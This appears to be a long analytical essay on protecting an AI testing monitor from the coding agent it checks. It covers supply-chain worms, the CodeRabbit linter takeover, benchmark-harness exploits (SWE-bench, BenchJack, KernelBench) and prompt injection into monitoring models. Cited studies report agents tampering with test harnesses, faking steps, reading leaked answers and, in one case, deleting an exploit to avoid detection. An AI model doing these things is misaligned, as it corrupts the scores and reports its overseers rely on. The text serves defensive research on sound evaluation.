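GitLab reported the flaw on 27 August. The maintainers accepted the report on 29 September and released a fix the next day. GitLab recommends that developers of similar tools either override every setting that can run a command, including one for each filter name the repository uses, or read the stored contents directly and compare them without Git's filters. The second option seems better for a monitor because it doesn't require a list of settings to override, and a monitor rarely needs the filters. GitLab says several other widely used coding agents have the same kind of flaw, but it is withholding details until fixes are available.

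Both attacks depend on a local settings file that Git doesn't copy when someone clones a repository from a server. The victim has to get the folder some other way, for example as an archive or through a shared drive. A monitor that inspects the coding agent's own working folder is therefore exposed. GitLab points out that a compromised agent can write the settings straight into a repository that someone cloned normally. So the agent should send its work to a server, and the monitor should make a fresh clone from there.

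### The linter outside the sandbox

The best-documented case of a reviewer running hostile code involves CodeRabbit, an AI service that reviews proposed code changes and posts comments beside them. CodeRabbit claimed on its website to have a million repositories under review. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how Amiet and colleagues at Kudelski Security took control of one of CodeRabbit's servers in January 2025.

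Besides asking a language model about each change, CodeRabbit ran dozens of conventional analysis tools. One was RuboCop, a linter for Ruby. RuboCop's configuration file can name extensions, which are Ruby programs that RuboCop loads and runs. CodeRabbit took this file from the repository under review. Anyone who could submit a change could therefore choose a program for CodeRabbit to run, and submitting a change required only a free trial account.

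CodeRabbit had a sandbox for such tools, but RuboCop was running outside it, on a production server. Like most programs, RuboCop had inherited the environment variables of the program that started it. These are named values that companies often use to give programs secrets. Amiet's code collected the variables and sent them to a machine he controlled. They included keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, a database's address and password, an encryption password, and the private key with which CodeRabbit identified itself to GitHub, none of which RuboCop needed to check a Ruby file.

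The GitHub key could have done the most damage. CodeRabbit's customers had given it permission to read and change their code in both public and private repositories, and anyone with the key could use that permission. An attacker could have copied private code, rewritten a project's history or replaced the files its users download. The key also gave access to CodeRabbit's own private repositories, because the company used its product to review its own code.

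Amiet's figure of one million accessible repositories comes from CodeRabbit's website. He thinks it likely includes repositories on other platforms, so the GitHub key alone probably gave access to fewer. The GitHub app had more than 80,000 installations, each covering at least one repository. Amiet tried the key on only a couple of them to confirm that it worked, and he stopped exploring the server because he feared disrupting it.

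CodeRabbit reviewed the hostile change and correctly warned of a critical security risk in a comment, while its own server was running the code. The model did not detect that the linter, another part of the same service, was executing it, and the warning did not stop the linter or prevent the takeover.

Kudelski reported the flaw on 24 January. CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) gives the timetable of the repair:

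- Within one hour, staff had confirmed the flaw and switched RuboCop off.
- Within three hours, they had replaced all the relevant keys and passwords.
- Within twelve hours, they had moved RuboCop into the sandbox.

CodeRabbit then checked its other services, found that only RuboCop had run outside the sandbox, and added automatic checks to stop anyone deploying a service outside it again. Kudelski and CodeRabbit both published their accounts on 19 August 2025.

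CodeRabbit claims in the heading of its statement that no customer data was accessed, but in the text it says only that the investigation found no evidence of access or malicious activity. The company doesn't explain which records it searched. Someone who had stolen the GitHub key earlier could have used it from any computer, leaving most of the traces in GitHub's logs. Still, nobody has reported any misuse, and replacing the keys within hours limited what a thief could do afterwards.

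Amiet thinks it would be hopeless to try to stop dozens of tools from running a repository's code, since an update to any of them might give attackers a new way to run it. He advises assuming that the tools will run the code, and isolating them with no inherited secrets and as little network access as possible. CodeRabbit already had most of these protections, but they didn't cover one tool. Other companies he contacted about similar flaws never replied, and he wrote that their products were still vulnerable.

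### Libraries that arrive at install time

A poisoned dependency is harder to find than hostile code or settings stored in the project folder. A dependency is a library that a project needs to work, and a JavaScript project lists it in the repository as one line with a name and a version. The monitor downloads the code itself from a public registry when it runs the package manager, usually npm, so a reviewer could read every file in the repository without seeing that code. The library has dependencies too, so one line can bring in hundreds of packages.

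In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm's registry. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reports that it compromised more than 500 packages. Once running, the worm searched the machine for credentials, especially keys for GitHub and the large cloud services, and sent them to its author. It then logged in to npm as the developer whose credentials it had found, inserted itself into that developer's other packages and published new versions, so anyone who installed them could spread the worm further.

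These packages had familiar names and honest maintainers before the attack, so a coding agent that added one to a project would have been making an ordinary choice. A monitor testing that project would then have run the worm on its own machine. If the worm could reach a publishing key from there, the monitor would also have helped spread it.

A second wave hit almost 500 packages that November, according to NCSC New Zealand's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025). By October 2026, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) described the cycle of installing, stealing credentials and republishing as ordinary. Counts of affected packages are rough. For ChainDrop, a worm of August 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more than 400 packages, while TechRadar's *New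 ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports more than 1,300 on the same day.

One victim in October 2026 was Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents and the code they write in isolated environments. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that attackers published a malicious version of the library customers install to use the service. The malicious code ran on the customer's own machine during installation. The attackers didn't need to breach Tensorlake's isolation, because the customer hadn't started using it yet. A company might well install a library like this to make its monitor safer.

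### What pinning, lockfiles and mirrors prevent

A project can pin a library to one exact version instead of accepting the newest one that fits, but this controls only the libraries the project names itself. A lockfile records the exact version of every package, including the dependencies of dependencies, usually with a checksum so that npm can detect changed contents. An installation that follows the lockfile won't fetch a poisoned version that a worm publishes after the lockfile was made.

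But if someone created the lockfile while the poisoned version was the newest one, npm will fetch that version every time, and the checksum will match. Something like this could have happened with a malicious release in September 2026, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*. The release was the latest version of its package for less than 36 minutes. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, advises treating any lockfile that names it as a warning sign in itself. In the running example, the coding agent writes the lockfile, so it could also specify the malicious version deliberately.

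The same release carried a valid provenance record, a signed statement of where and from which source code a package was built. The attacker could change the project's source, so the official build process built the attacker's code and signed the result. CloudSEK notes that provenance doesn't show whether the source code was trustworthy.

An offline mirror is the company's own copy of the packages it allows. The monitor installs from the mirror with no connection to the internet, so a package outside the collection can't get in, and a worm that does get in has no obvious way to send credentials out. The mirror keeps whatever it has copied, though. If it copied a poisoned version on the day of the attack, it will go on supplying that version after npm has deleted it, and CISA accordingly told organisations to search their stored packages for affected versions. (A mirror that several test runs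 share can also let one run contaminate another.)

The company can reduce this danger by waiting a few days before it copies anything new. Researchers caught the malicious Tensorlake release after about 11 minutes, so a one-day delay would have kept it out. Waiting only works if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. npm now scans packages before it releases them, but ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports that in September 2026 four packages got through with a worm whose exact file researchers had known since May. The company therefore can't expect the scanner to catch a new worm.

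npm itself became safer in July 2026. Version 12 no longer runs the install scripts of a project's dependencies unless the project has approved them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). It also refuses, by default, to fetch dependencies straight from Git repositories or web addresses. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) gives a striking reason for the rule about Git. A dependency fetched that way could bring a settings file that substituted another program for Git itself, and this worked even for users who had told npm to ignore all scripts.

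These defaults would have stopped the install-time part of many attacks, but they suit a developer better than a monitor. According to its documentation, npm stores approvals in package.json, a file in the project's own folder. The project's maintainers can discuss each approval before accepting it, but when a monitor inspects somebody else's repository, that repository's author has written the list of scripts that may run. Stephane Robert also points out on his blog that version 12 blocks only the install scripts of dependencies, so the project's own still run. A monitor should therefore discard the approvals it finds in a repository and either turn off the project's own scripts or run them only in a sandbox.

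Even when install scripts are blocked, a library's ordinary code runs as soon as a test loads it. coderbyheart's *npm 12 stops running your dependencies' code* gives the example of an infected testing tool, which can do anything its user can do once the user starts it. The September release that CloudSEK investigated ran only when someone launched the program, not during installation. Blocking install scripts does give the operator time between downloading the code and running it to cut the network connection and remove any credentials.

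### A reviewer that assembles the attack itself

A monitor can also trigger hostile code by investigating a project. Claude Code has a command that reviews a project for security problems, and researchers at Checkmarx, which sells code-scanning tools, tested it soon after Anthropic introduced it. *Bypassing Claude Code*, their report, found that the command loads parts of the project during its analysis and writes and runs small tests.

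In one trial, Claude wrote a test to find out what a function with a meaningless name did, and the test sent a live query to a database. The query only asked for the version number, but the test would have run the function even if it had deleted old records. In another trial, the researchers split a command across several files and surrounded it with plausible code. Claude became suspicious, joined the pieces to see whether they were dangerous, and ran the result. The command opened the calculator, the traditional harmless proof that an attacker's code has run.

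Running tests doesn't guarantee a better verdict either. Checkmarx gave Claude some code with a real flaw in how it used pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables. Claude suspected the flaw and tried to exploit it with a simpler attack that didn't fit this case. When the attack failed, Claude dismissed the problem as a false alarm.

By default, Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs such a test. Checkmarx regards the behaviour as intended, so Anthropic had no single bug to fix. It advises keeping production passwords away from test code, using a sandbox, and expecting people to approve things they shouldn't. GitSpawn has since shown that the permission system can't be the only barrier, because a repository's command could run before Claude Code had asked for permission. A monitor that works through repositories overnight also has nobody to ask, except perhaps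 a second agent like the one Codex uses.

### Whether a monitor could just read

An operator might prefer a monitor that never runs code, but would have to make sure that its tools don't run any either. RuboCop and the decompiler in FireEye's appliance were both meant to analyse code without running it, yet both could be made to run hostile code. Even a monitor that sees only the changed lines depends on something else to produce the diff, and that step can run code too. A monitor can avoid running a project's code, but only by treating every file as plain text, with tools that ignore the project's settings and load none of its extensions.

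A monitor like that can also download the project's dependencies without running their scripts, then read them. This is difficult partly because there is so much code to read and partly because the decisive code may not be in the dependencies yet. The malware in the Tensorlake release could look up its controller's current address on the Ethereum blockchain, so its author could change where it connected without publishing a new version.

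Reading code also depends on getting all of it. In October 2026, JFrog researchers tracing another npm worm at first found signs of it in 26 GitHub repositories. ilSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* explains that the worm's main files were about 13 megabytes each, too large for GitHub's code search to index, and looked practically empty when the researchers requested them in the normal way. The researchers raised the count to 42 by reading Git's stored objects directly and checking the same owners' other repositories.

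The more common reason to run code is to find honest mistakes. Two requests that arrive at the same moment may overwrite each other's data. A program may use slightly more memory every hour until it crashes, work with one version of a library but fail with the next, or handle the sample database correctly but fail on the real one. The cause of such a fault is often visible in the code, but to find it by reading, a person would have to work out what the machine will do under conditions that may not appear in the code. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no method can do this for every program, although a careful reader can do it for many particular ones.

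Testing a program can also miss malware, because a test reveals only what happens under the conditions it creates. For example, a monitor that installs a program without launching it will see no harmful behavior from malware that activates only at launch.

It therefore makes sense for a monitor to read a change first, with tools that can't execute anything, and to run only the changes it accepts after reading. CodeRabbit's model identified Amiet's change as dangerous from the text. If the service had waited for that judgement and then stopped, RuboCop would never have loaded his extension. The sandbox would still be necessary for changes that the monitor wrongly accepts.

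## Code under test that changes the test harness

Suppose the company's monitor has read a change, found nothing suspicious and started the project's tests in a sandbox. Even if the sandbox prevents the code from stealing anything or sending anything out, the monitor may record a pass for a program that doesn't work. This can happen because the code under test often runs in the same process, file system or container as the software that reports whether it passed.

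Pytest, a popular program for running Python tests, loads a project's test files into its own process, and the tests load the project's code into the same process. Python lets that code replace almost any other code in the process, including the code that records whether a test passed or failed. Pytest then prints its results or saves them on a disk that the project's code can usually write to, and the harness reads them. The project's code could interfere at any of these points.

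A score depends on the submitted work, but also on things such as the tests, the test runner, the libraries they load, the clock and the results file. Before the harness records the score, the submission should be able to change only the submitted work. If it can change anything else the score depends on, it can change its own score without improving the work.

### Tampering, overfitting and leaked answers

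*Harness tampering* means changing the test harness, or the results it reads, so that the score no longer measures the work. It is a form of verdict corruption. Statistics on harness tampering often include two other ways of getting an undeserved pass.

An agent that can read the tests may overfit to them by writing code that handles the cases they contain and little else. The harness still works properly and reports the results accurately, but the tests are too narrow. This is evasion, and the monitor can reduce it by using tests the agent hasn't seen.

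The other is finding a leaked answer, for example in a repository's history, and submitting it. The submitted code may still be good. This is a serious problem for a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems) because it is supposed to measure whether the agent can solve the task. The company mostly wants code that works, so it should worry much more about tampering.

### What SWE-bench resets and what survives

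SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark for coding agents. It gives an agent a real bug report from GitHub and scores the agent's patch with the project's own tests. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe a flaw in how it does this. The scoring has four steps:

1. SWE-bench applies the agent's patch to the project inside a container.
2. It restores certain test files to their official versions, in case the agent has changed them.
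3. It runs the tests in the same container.
4. It reads the test output to find out which tests passed.

The second step restores only the files listed in the official change to the tests, so any other file the agent has added remains. Pytest automatically loads one kind of configuration file if it finds it at the top of a repository, and this file can make pytest call extra functions during a test run. Projects have good reasons to use these functions, such as preparing a database before the tests start, but the functions can also change the result pytest records for each test. Wang and colleagues wrote a nine-line file that did this, and it passed almost every task in SWE-bench without fixing any of the bugs.

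Pytest loads a file from the submission before it produces the test result, so code in the submission could have written that result. The evaluator accepts it because the evaluator chose the tests and started them itself.

SWE-bench could also delete or restore this configuration file, which would stop this exploit, but the patched code would still run in the same process as the tests. The company's monitor is in a weaker position than SWE-bench, because the coding agent may have written most of the project's tests and there may be no official versions to restore.

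### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

To find out how common such flaws are, Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. They used Claude Code as the agent. BenchJack first works out how the benchmark runs and where its evaluator handles material that the agent under test controls. It then looks for eight kinds of flaw:

- The agent and the evaluator share an environment.
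- The agent can reach the answers.
- The evaluator executes or unsafely parses something the agent controls.
- The agent's text can give instructions to a language model acting as judge.
- The scorer accepts an answer because it contains certain words.
- The scoring logic has gaps.
- The evaluator trusts output that the agent can influence.
- The agent has permissions it doesn't need.

Finally, BenchJack builds an exploit meant to get the highest score without doing any of the tasks. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation. Anyone can then check the findings by running the exploit and looking at the score.

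| Benchmark | Tasks | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Trusts output the agent can influence |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | Shared environment, trusted output |
| FrontierSWE | 17 | Shared environment, trusted output |
| SkillsBench | 88 | Shared environment |
| Terminal-Bench | 89 | Shared environment |
| OSWorld | 369 | Trusts output the agent can influence |
| NetArena | 5,030 | Executes or unsafely parses agent-controlled data |
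| AgentBench | 903 | Executes or unsafely parses agent-controlled data |
| MLE-Bench | 75 | Reachable answers, gaps in scoring logic |
| WebArena | 812 | Reachable answers, weak text matching |

BenchJack produced a working exploit for all ten benchmarks, with near-perfect scores on nine. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks vary more. In the first eight rows of the table, the main flaw is a failure to isolate the submission from the scorer or from what the scorer reads.

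BenchJack reported 219 flaws, but that total is a poor measure of their severity. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Relatively few were in shared environments, but one such flaw could make every task exploitable.

Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark against the exploit BenchJack had found. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when they ran BenchJack again on the patched benchmarks, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four of them. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable.

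AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro improved. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of their tasks were exploitable, and BenchJack could no longer exploit WebArena or OSWorld at all, though a better attacker might. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' original designs. Where the agent and evaluator run in the same process, they write, "a code-only patch cannot move the trust boundary back into place". That seems right in general, although SWE-bench Pro had the same kind of main flaw as SWE-bench Verified and patching it still worked well.

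### How often agents do this, and what it says about intent

An agent that tampers with a harness may simply be seeking a high score by any route that works. It is deliberately deceptive only if it acts in order to make somebody believe something false. Both kinds of tampering can produce identical files, so what a study can show about intent depends on its design. Wang and colleagues told an auditor to find exploits, so its results show that the benchmarks are vulnerable but give no evidence of what an ordinary agent would try.

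The same is true of Terminal Wrench, an audit of five public benchmarks in which agents work through a command line. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) reports that over 15% of the benchmarks' tasks could be gamed. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher figure of 409 tasks out of 1,860, or 22%. Bercovich co-wrote the audit and also worked on the verifier-hardening paper. Terminal Wrench lists 331 exploitable environments, but it and the verifier-hardening paper both count 3,632 successful cheating runs, so they are very probably describing the same runs and counting the environments differently.

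For the audit, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each task and told them to pass it without solving it. The models couldn't see the checking code. A language model then judged which passing runs had cheated, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked the first 49 environments with a confirmed cheat. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the better-known benchmarks, 47 of 89 tasks were exploitable.

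These figures cover more than harness tampering. In some runs, the agent tampered with the harness by replacing a program that the checker relied on. In others, the check was weak. For example, one agent had to add a setting to a configuration file and wrote it as a comment, which has no effect, but it passed because the checker only searched for the words. The share of tasks open to tampering alone is presumably lower than 22%.

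Studies that don't tell agents to cheat come closer to measuring what agents are inclined to do. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models realistic jobs, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs, without mentioning cheating or oversight in the instructions. A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the right answers, and a rule-based program searched the record of each run for six kinds of exploit.

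The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Tampering was one of the two main types for four models, including OpenAI's o3, but it accounted for less than a quarter of exploits across all models. Faking or skipping intermediate steps was the most common type, followed by reading answers from files the task hadn't mentioned. On harder versions of the tasks, with the same opportunities to cheat, the share rose for all 13 models. The two Claude models with no exploits on the standard tasks reached 1.8% and 1.2%. These increases are too small to mean much individually, but a rise in every model is unlikely to be due to chance. None of the models is newer than Opus 4.5, so these figures may not describe the agents companies use now.

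Where their reasoning was visible, the models explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, typically as a sensible way to save time. One reasoned that changing the number of iterations would improve the reported speed more easily than rewriting the program. This looks like score-seeking, since the models did not describe plans to fool anyone. But Thaman warns that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its decision, and the models gave no reason for the other 28% of exploits.

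*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured two kinds of cheating separately instead of combining them into a single exploit rate. Agents had to improve a machine-learning model, and could cheat by changing the script that computed its score or by using the held-out test data during training. The study used two small language models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Without being told to cheat, the agents changed the scoring script in half of all runs but never used the test data during training.

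I would put little weight on that 50%.

 

Atinafu and Cohen counted any proposed change to the scoring script as an attempt, whatever the reason for it. They also pooled two agent designs in equal numbers, so a rate of exactly one half could mean that one design always edited the script and the other never did. Reported scores tended to exceed the true ones in these runs, so the edits mattered, but a small model could produce the same pattern by rewriting the wrong file by mistake.

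In *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team used an automated reviewer to check the full record of runs by one of its coding models, Qwen-Turbo, during training. The model overfitted to visible tests in 30% of runs, tampered with the harness in 8.25%, tampered with the tests in 3.69%, and retrieved an existing solution in 4.32%. About 60% of all runs passed, compared with 41% of runs with harness tampering and 72% of runs in which the model retrieved a solution.

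The low success rate might mean that the model interferes with the harness mainly when it is stuck. It might also mean, as the Qwen Team suggest, that earlier repairs to the environment had made tampering less effective. Neither explanation requires deception. Concealment would be stronger evidence of deception, and Wang and colleagues cite one case from Anthropic in which a model deleted its exploit after using it, which they interpret as an attempt to avoid detection.

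A test that examines only the finished code can't reveal this behaviour. The Qwen Team therefore added a monitor that read every command during training and penalised suspicious ones. The share of runs that passed while triggering the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench. But the same type of monitor measured the fall, so part of it could come from cheating that the monitor doesn't detect.

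### Repairs, from weakest to strongest

The weakest fix is to restore the test files before running them, as SWE-bench does. This stops an agent from passing by editing the tests, as long as the list of files to restore is complete. Bercovich recommends copying the tests in only after the agent has finished, so that it can't read them either. He also recommends testing a new component with a clean copy of the rest of the project, because the agent may have altered something the component depends on. Even with these measures, the submitted code runs alongside the tests and can interfere with them.

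A stronger repair is to lock the evaluator. Atinafu and Cohen kept an untouched copy of the scoring script outside the agent's workspace and took the score from that. They tested this with a scripted attacker that always tried both forms of cheating:

| Protection | Changed the score by tampering | Used the test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Locked evaluator | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% |
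| Both | 0% | 0% |

Locking the evaluator also reduced successful tampering by the ordinary agents from 50% to zero. It increased those agents' median running time by about 25–31%, but full protection added only about 2% to runs where the agent changed nothing. The defenses worked this well partly because the attacks were simple. The locked script still has to evaluate a model that the agent trained, and if that model is a pickle file, loading it could run the agent's code inside the trusted scorer. Atinafu and Cohen leave attacks through stored objects to future work.

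Thaman's hardened environment combined several such measures. It kept the agent away from the scoring files, checked each step of the work, and rejected badly formed results. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). However, the agents weren't trying to defeat the new measures, and one that tried to might succeed more often.

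The next step is to score the work in a fresh environment. The harness discards the container in which the agent worked, creates a new one, and copies in only the files it needs to judge. Modified system programs and forgotten background processes should then not carry over. This protection depends on which files the harness copies. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to fix a function in the astronomy library Astropy. The harness copied the whole project folder into a fresh container, including altered tests. Copying only the file that contained the function prevented this.

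Even then, the tests called the function inside their own process, so the submitted code could interfere with the tools they used to compare answers. The strongest fix is to check the answers in a separate process that the program can't reach. The harness sends the program input, receives its output, and compares that output with the right answer. If the program prints "all tests passed", the harness treats that text as a wrong answer.

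This leaves the output as the only overlap between W and D. An agent can still overfit if it can guess the inputs, so the tests should use inputs it hasn't seen. The harness must also contain the right answer or a way to check answers.

### Defences built by weaker models

Repairing thousands of tests by hand would take too long, and the agents that attack them will keep getting better. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues tested whether a weaker model could make repairs that withstand attacks by stronger models.

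The method first moves the scoring into a fresh sandbox. An attacker model then tries to pass each task without solving it. It can read the scoring code, which partly makes up for its weakness. If an attack succeeds, a fixer model studies it and proposes a repair. The system accepts the repair only if it passes a review, known honest solutions still work, and a new attempt at the task succeeds. The attacker then tries again, for up to 15 rounds.

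GPT-5.6-Luna did this for 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench. Three stronger models then attacked the results, with three attempts at each task. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Attacking model | Could read the scoring code | Original | Fresh sandbox only | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | No | 43.5 | 19.9 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Yes | 82.4 | 89.9 | 49.3 |
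| Claude Opus 5 | No | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 23.2 | 19.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 83.3 | 78.4 | 40.2 |

The defences worked fairly well against stronger models that couldn't read the scoring code, but only partly against those that could. Opus 5 still beat 71.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, and an agent that gets several tries needs only one success. A company can keep its scoring code private, but would be unwise to rely on that if it uses a public test harness or lets its coding agent read the repository that contains it.

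A fresh sandbox made little difference to attackers who could read the scoring code, because they could target whatever still crossed into the sandbox or exploit mistakes in the checks. But the sandbox was still necessary. When Zeng and colleagues removed it and kept the rest of the method, Opus 5, given a list of published tricks, succeeded in 82.0% of attempts, compared with 5.2% under the full method.

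Opus 5's success rate on honest attempts was 93.1% with the original tests and 91.2% after the full process. Without the checks on each repair, it fell to 71.2%, because many repairs blocked legitimate solutions along with the attacks. A monitor using such repairs would reject a lot of good code. The full process cost about $1.45 per task in model fees, excluding some of the calls.

It is uncertain whether the method will work against future models, because the attackers here were stronger than Luna but belonged to roughly the same generation. Zeng and colleagues also selected tasks that Luna could complete when given the reference solution, so the results may not apply to tasks Luna can't do at all. GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the three attackers, also judged which attacks counted as cheating.

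### When the program has to run to be judged

A fresh sandbox protects the scorer best when the agent's output is inert, such as a table of numbers. But the output is often a program, and the monitor has to run it to find out whether it works, so the submitted code runs in the new sandbox too.

In KernelBench, an agent must write a kernel, a small program for a graphics processor, that gives the same answers as an existing one but runs faster. Scoring is difficult because the scorer must time the kernel as well as check its answers, and a kernel that runs in the same process as the timer can interfere with the timing.

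Zeng and colleagues used a fresh sandbox and also measured the time from a separate process with an external profiler. Among attackers that couldn't read the scoring code, GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 85.5% to zero and Opus 5's from 93.1% to 3.1%. Attackers that could read it still succeeded in 74% to 97% of attempts. After the repair rounds, in which GPT-5.6-Terra replaced Luna, the range was 44% to 81%. Every attacker still beat at least three quarters of the tasks at least once.

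One task, which asked for a faster way to average the numbers in a large table, shows why an accurate timer wasn't enough. The fixer made five repairs:

| What the submission could exploit | Repair |
|---|---|
| It could overwrite saved reference answers | Copy only the solution file into the sandbox |
| It could read the reference answers | Run the submission before the answers exist |
| It could alter the reference program | Protect that program and give the submission fewer permissions |
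| The scorer checked answers only before it started timing | Check the answer from every timed run |
| Every timed run used the same input | Supply a new input each time |

The first three repairs keep the submission away from the scorer's files. The last two address the kernel's failure to do the full calculation while the external timer ran, although the timer itself was accurate. The running time is useful only if the scorer also confirms that the kernel did the work during that time. After the fifth repair, the attacking model's next three attempts all failed.

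A separate container can increase the risk if it gives the submitted code more permissions. Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SINGULARITY-BENCH*, asked agents to build whole AI systems, such as software for training a model or serving it to users. They first used Harbor, a common evaluation framework, which runs the agent with limited permissions and then checks its work by running it in another container with full administrator rights. The agent's code therefore gained those rights, and attacks succeeded on all six tasks.

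Their replacement, Breakwater, adds a stage between the two, where the submitted code runs with restricted permissions, away from the privileged checker. Breakwater also stops any processes the agent has left running and keeps its logs where the agent can't read or change them. It caught all the attacks that Zhou and colleagues list. But they designed it in response to such attacks, so an attacker who had studied Breakwater would be a harder test. They also told the attacking model what to do, so the model's success doesn't show what agents normally attempt. They mention one informal run in which an agent without such instructions broke a rule about which models it could use.

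The company's monitor can establish some facts about a running program without relying on what the program reports. It can choose the input after the agent has handed over the code, do its own comparison of the output, and time the run with its own clock. The operating system outside the sandbox can measure how much memory and processor time the program used, and a separate machine can record its network traffic. If the program is supposed to change a database, the monitor can keep the database on another machine and inspect it afterwards.

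Some useful information is available only from inside the process that runs the program under test. A coverage tool, which records which lines of code ran, normally works within that process, so the program could falsify the record. The program could also falsify the result of an assertion, a line of code that checks some condition as the program runs. The monitor can still use such information to look for accidental bugs, but it shouldn't rely on it to pass the code.

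Many tests call a library's functions directly, but the monitor can run these tests without sharing a process with the library. A small program inside the sandbox calls the function and sends back the result, and the monitor compares it with the correct value outside the sandbox. The library's code can interfere with the small program, but this does little to help it pass the test, because the result still has to be correct. This method works well for numbers and text. It is harder to use for functions that return complicated objects, because the monitor has to convert each object to plain data before comparing it, without using a format like pickle.

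A program that can recognise a test, for example from an unusual input or an empty database, can behave correctly during the test and differently afterwards, even if the monitor takes every measurement from outside the program. The monitor can make tests harder to recognise by using inputs and conditions that resemble ordinary use.

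## Text in files and outputs that the monitoring model obeys

A testing monitor's language model has to read what the run produced, however well the company isolates the code under test, and the coding agent wrote much of what the model reads. This text can do harm without a parser bug or a running process if the model treats it as an instruction.

### Why a model doesn't separate instructions from data

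As David C pointed out, a language model reads the operator's instructions and the artifact's contents as one stream of text. The surrounding software puts a marker before each part to show its source, but the markers are tokens too. Nothing in the model's computation stops a sentence in a log from having the same kind of influence as a sentence from the operator.

Developers therefore train models to respect the markers. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) explains that OpenAI's published rules rank the operator's system messages above user messages and give tool results, such as the output of a command, "no authority". This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. Training makes a model less likely to obey instructions in a log, but it doesn't block them the way a file permission blocks access to a file.

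Developers cannot simply train a monitor to ignore every instruction it finds, because a useful monitor has to act on some of them. A README explains how to start the program, and an error message may name a missing library and the command that installs it.

| Text the monitor reads | How the artifact's author controls it | Why operators overlook it |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and documentation | Writes them | They are supposed to guide the reader |
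| File names | Chooses them | They appear in listings even if the monitor never opens the files |
| Descriptions of changes | Writes them | The monitor often reads them before the code |
| Error messages | Chooses the names and values they quote | They come from a compiler or test runner that the operator trusts |
| Program output and logs | Writes the code that prints them | The text may not exist until the program runs |
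| Tool responses | May supply the web page or database record that the tool fetches | They look like the tool's own answer |

Searching the repository beforehand won't reliably find hostile text, because a running program can assemble a sentence that appears in none of its files.

### Comparing the monitor with one that never obeys

Defining when such text has done harm is hard, because a monitor is supposed to be influenced by what it reads. A rule that nothing in the repository may affect its behaviour would stop it from working. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes comparing the system with a reference system whose model never obeys untrusted text. Both systems follow the same plan, fixed before either reads anything untrusted, and the same gatekeeper program allows or refuses each request they make. The real system is *relatively secure* if it has no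 leak that the reference system lacks.

Dongol defines a leak by comparing two runs. Each run r has secrets Sec(r), inputs from the attacker Act(r), and results the attacker can observe Obs(r). Runs r₁ and r₂ leak the difference between secrets σ₁ and σ₂ if

Sec(r₁) = σ₁, Sec(r₂) = σ₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂).

The attacker sends the same input in two runs and can tell from the output which secret the system held in each. For every such pair of runs, the reference must also have a pair that starts from the same memory and trusted inputs and leaks the difference between the same two secrets. The attacker may send the reference a different input to cause this leak.

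Suppose the company's monitor tells the coding agent which hidden test input made its program fail. If the model obeys a comment in the repository telling it to reveal that input, the monitor still passes Dongol's test, because the agent could have learned the input by submitting a program that fails on it. The monitor fails the test if a comment gets the model to put its access key in the report, because the reference never reports the key.

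The basic definition is lenient about how much a monitor reveals. A monitor that obeys a comment might reveal all the hidden inputs at once, while an ordinary submission reveals only one. The monitor would still pass, because any two sets of hidden inputs differ somewhere and some submission would expose that difference. Dongol also gives a stricter version that rejects this disclosure, because it requires the matching input to the reference to be chosen without knowledge of the secrets.

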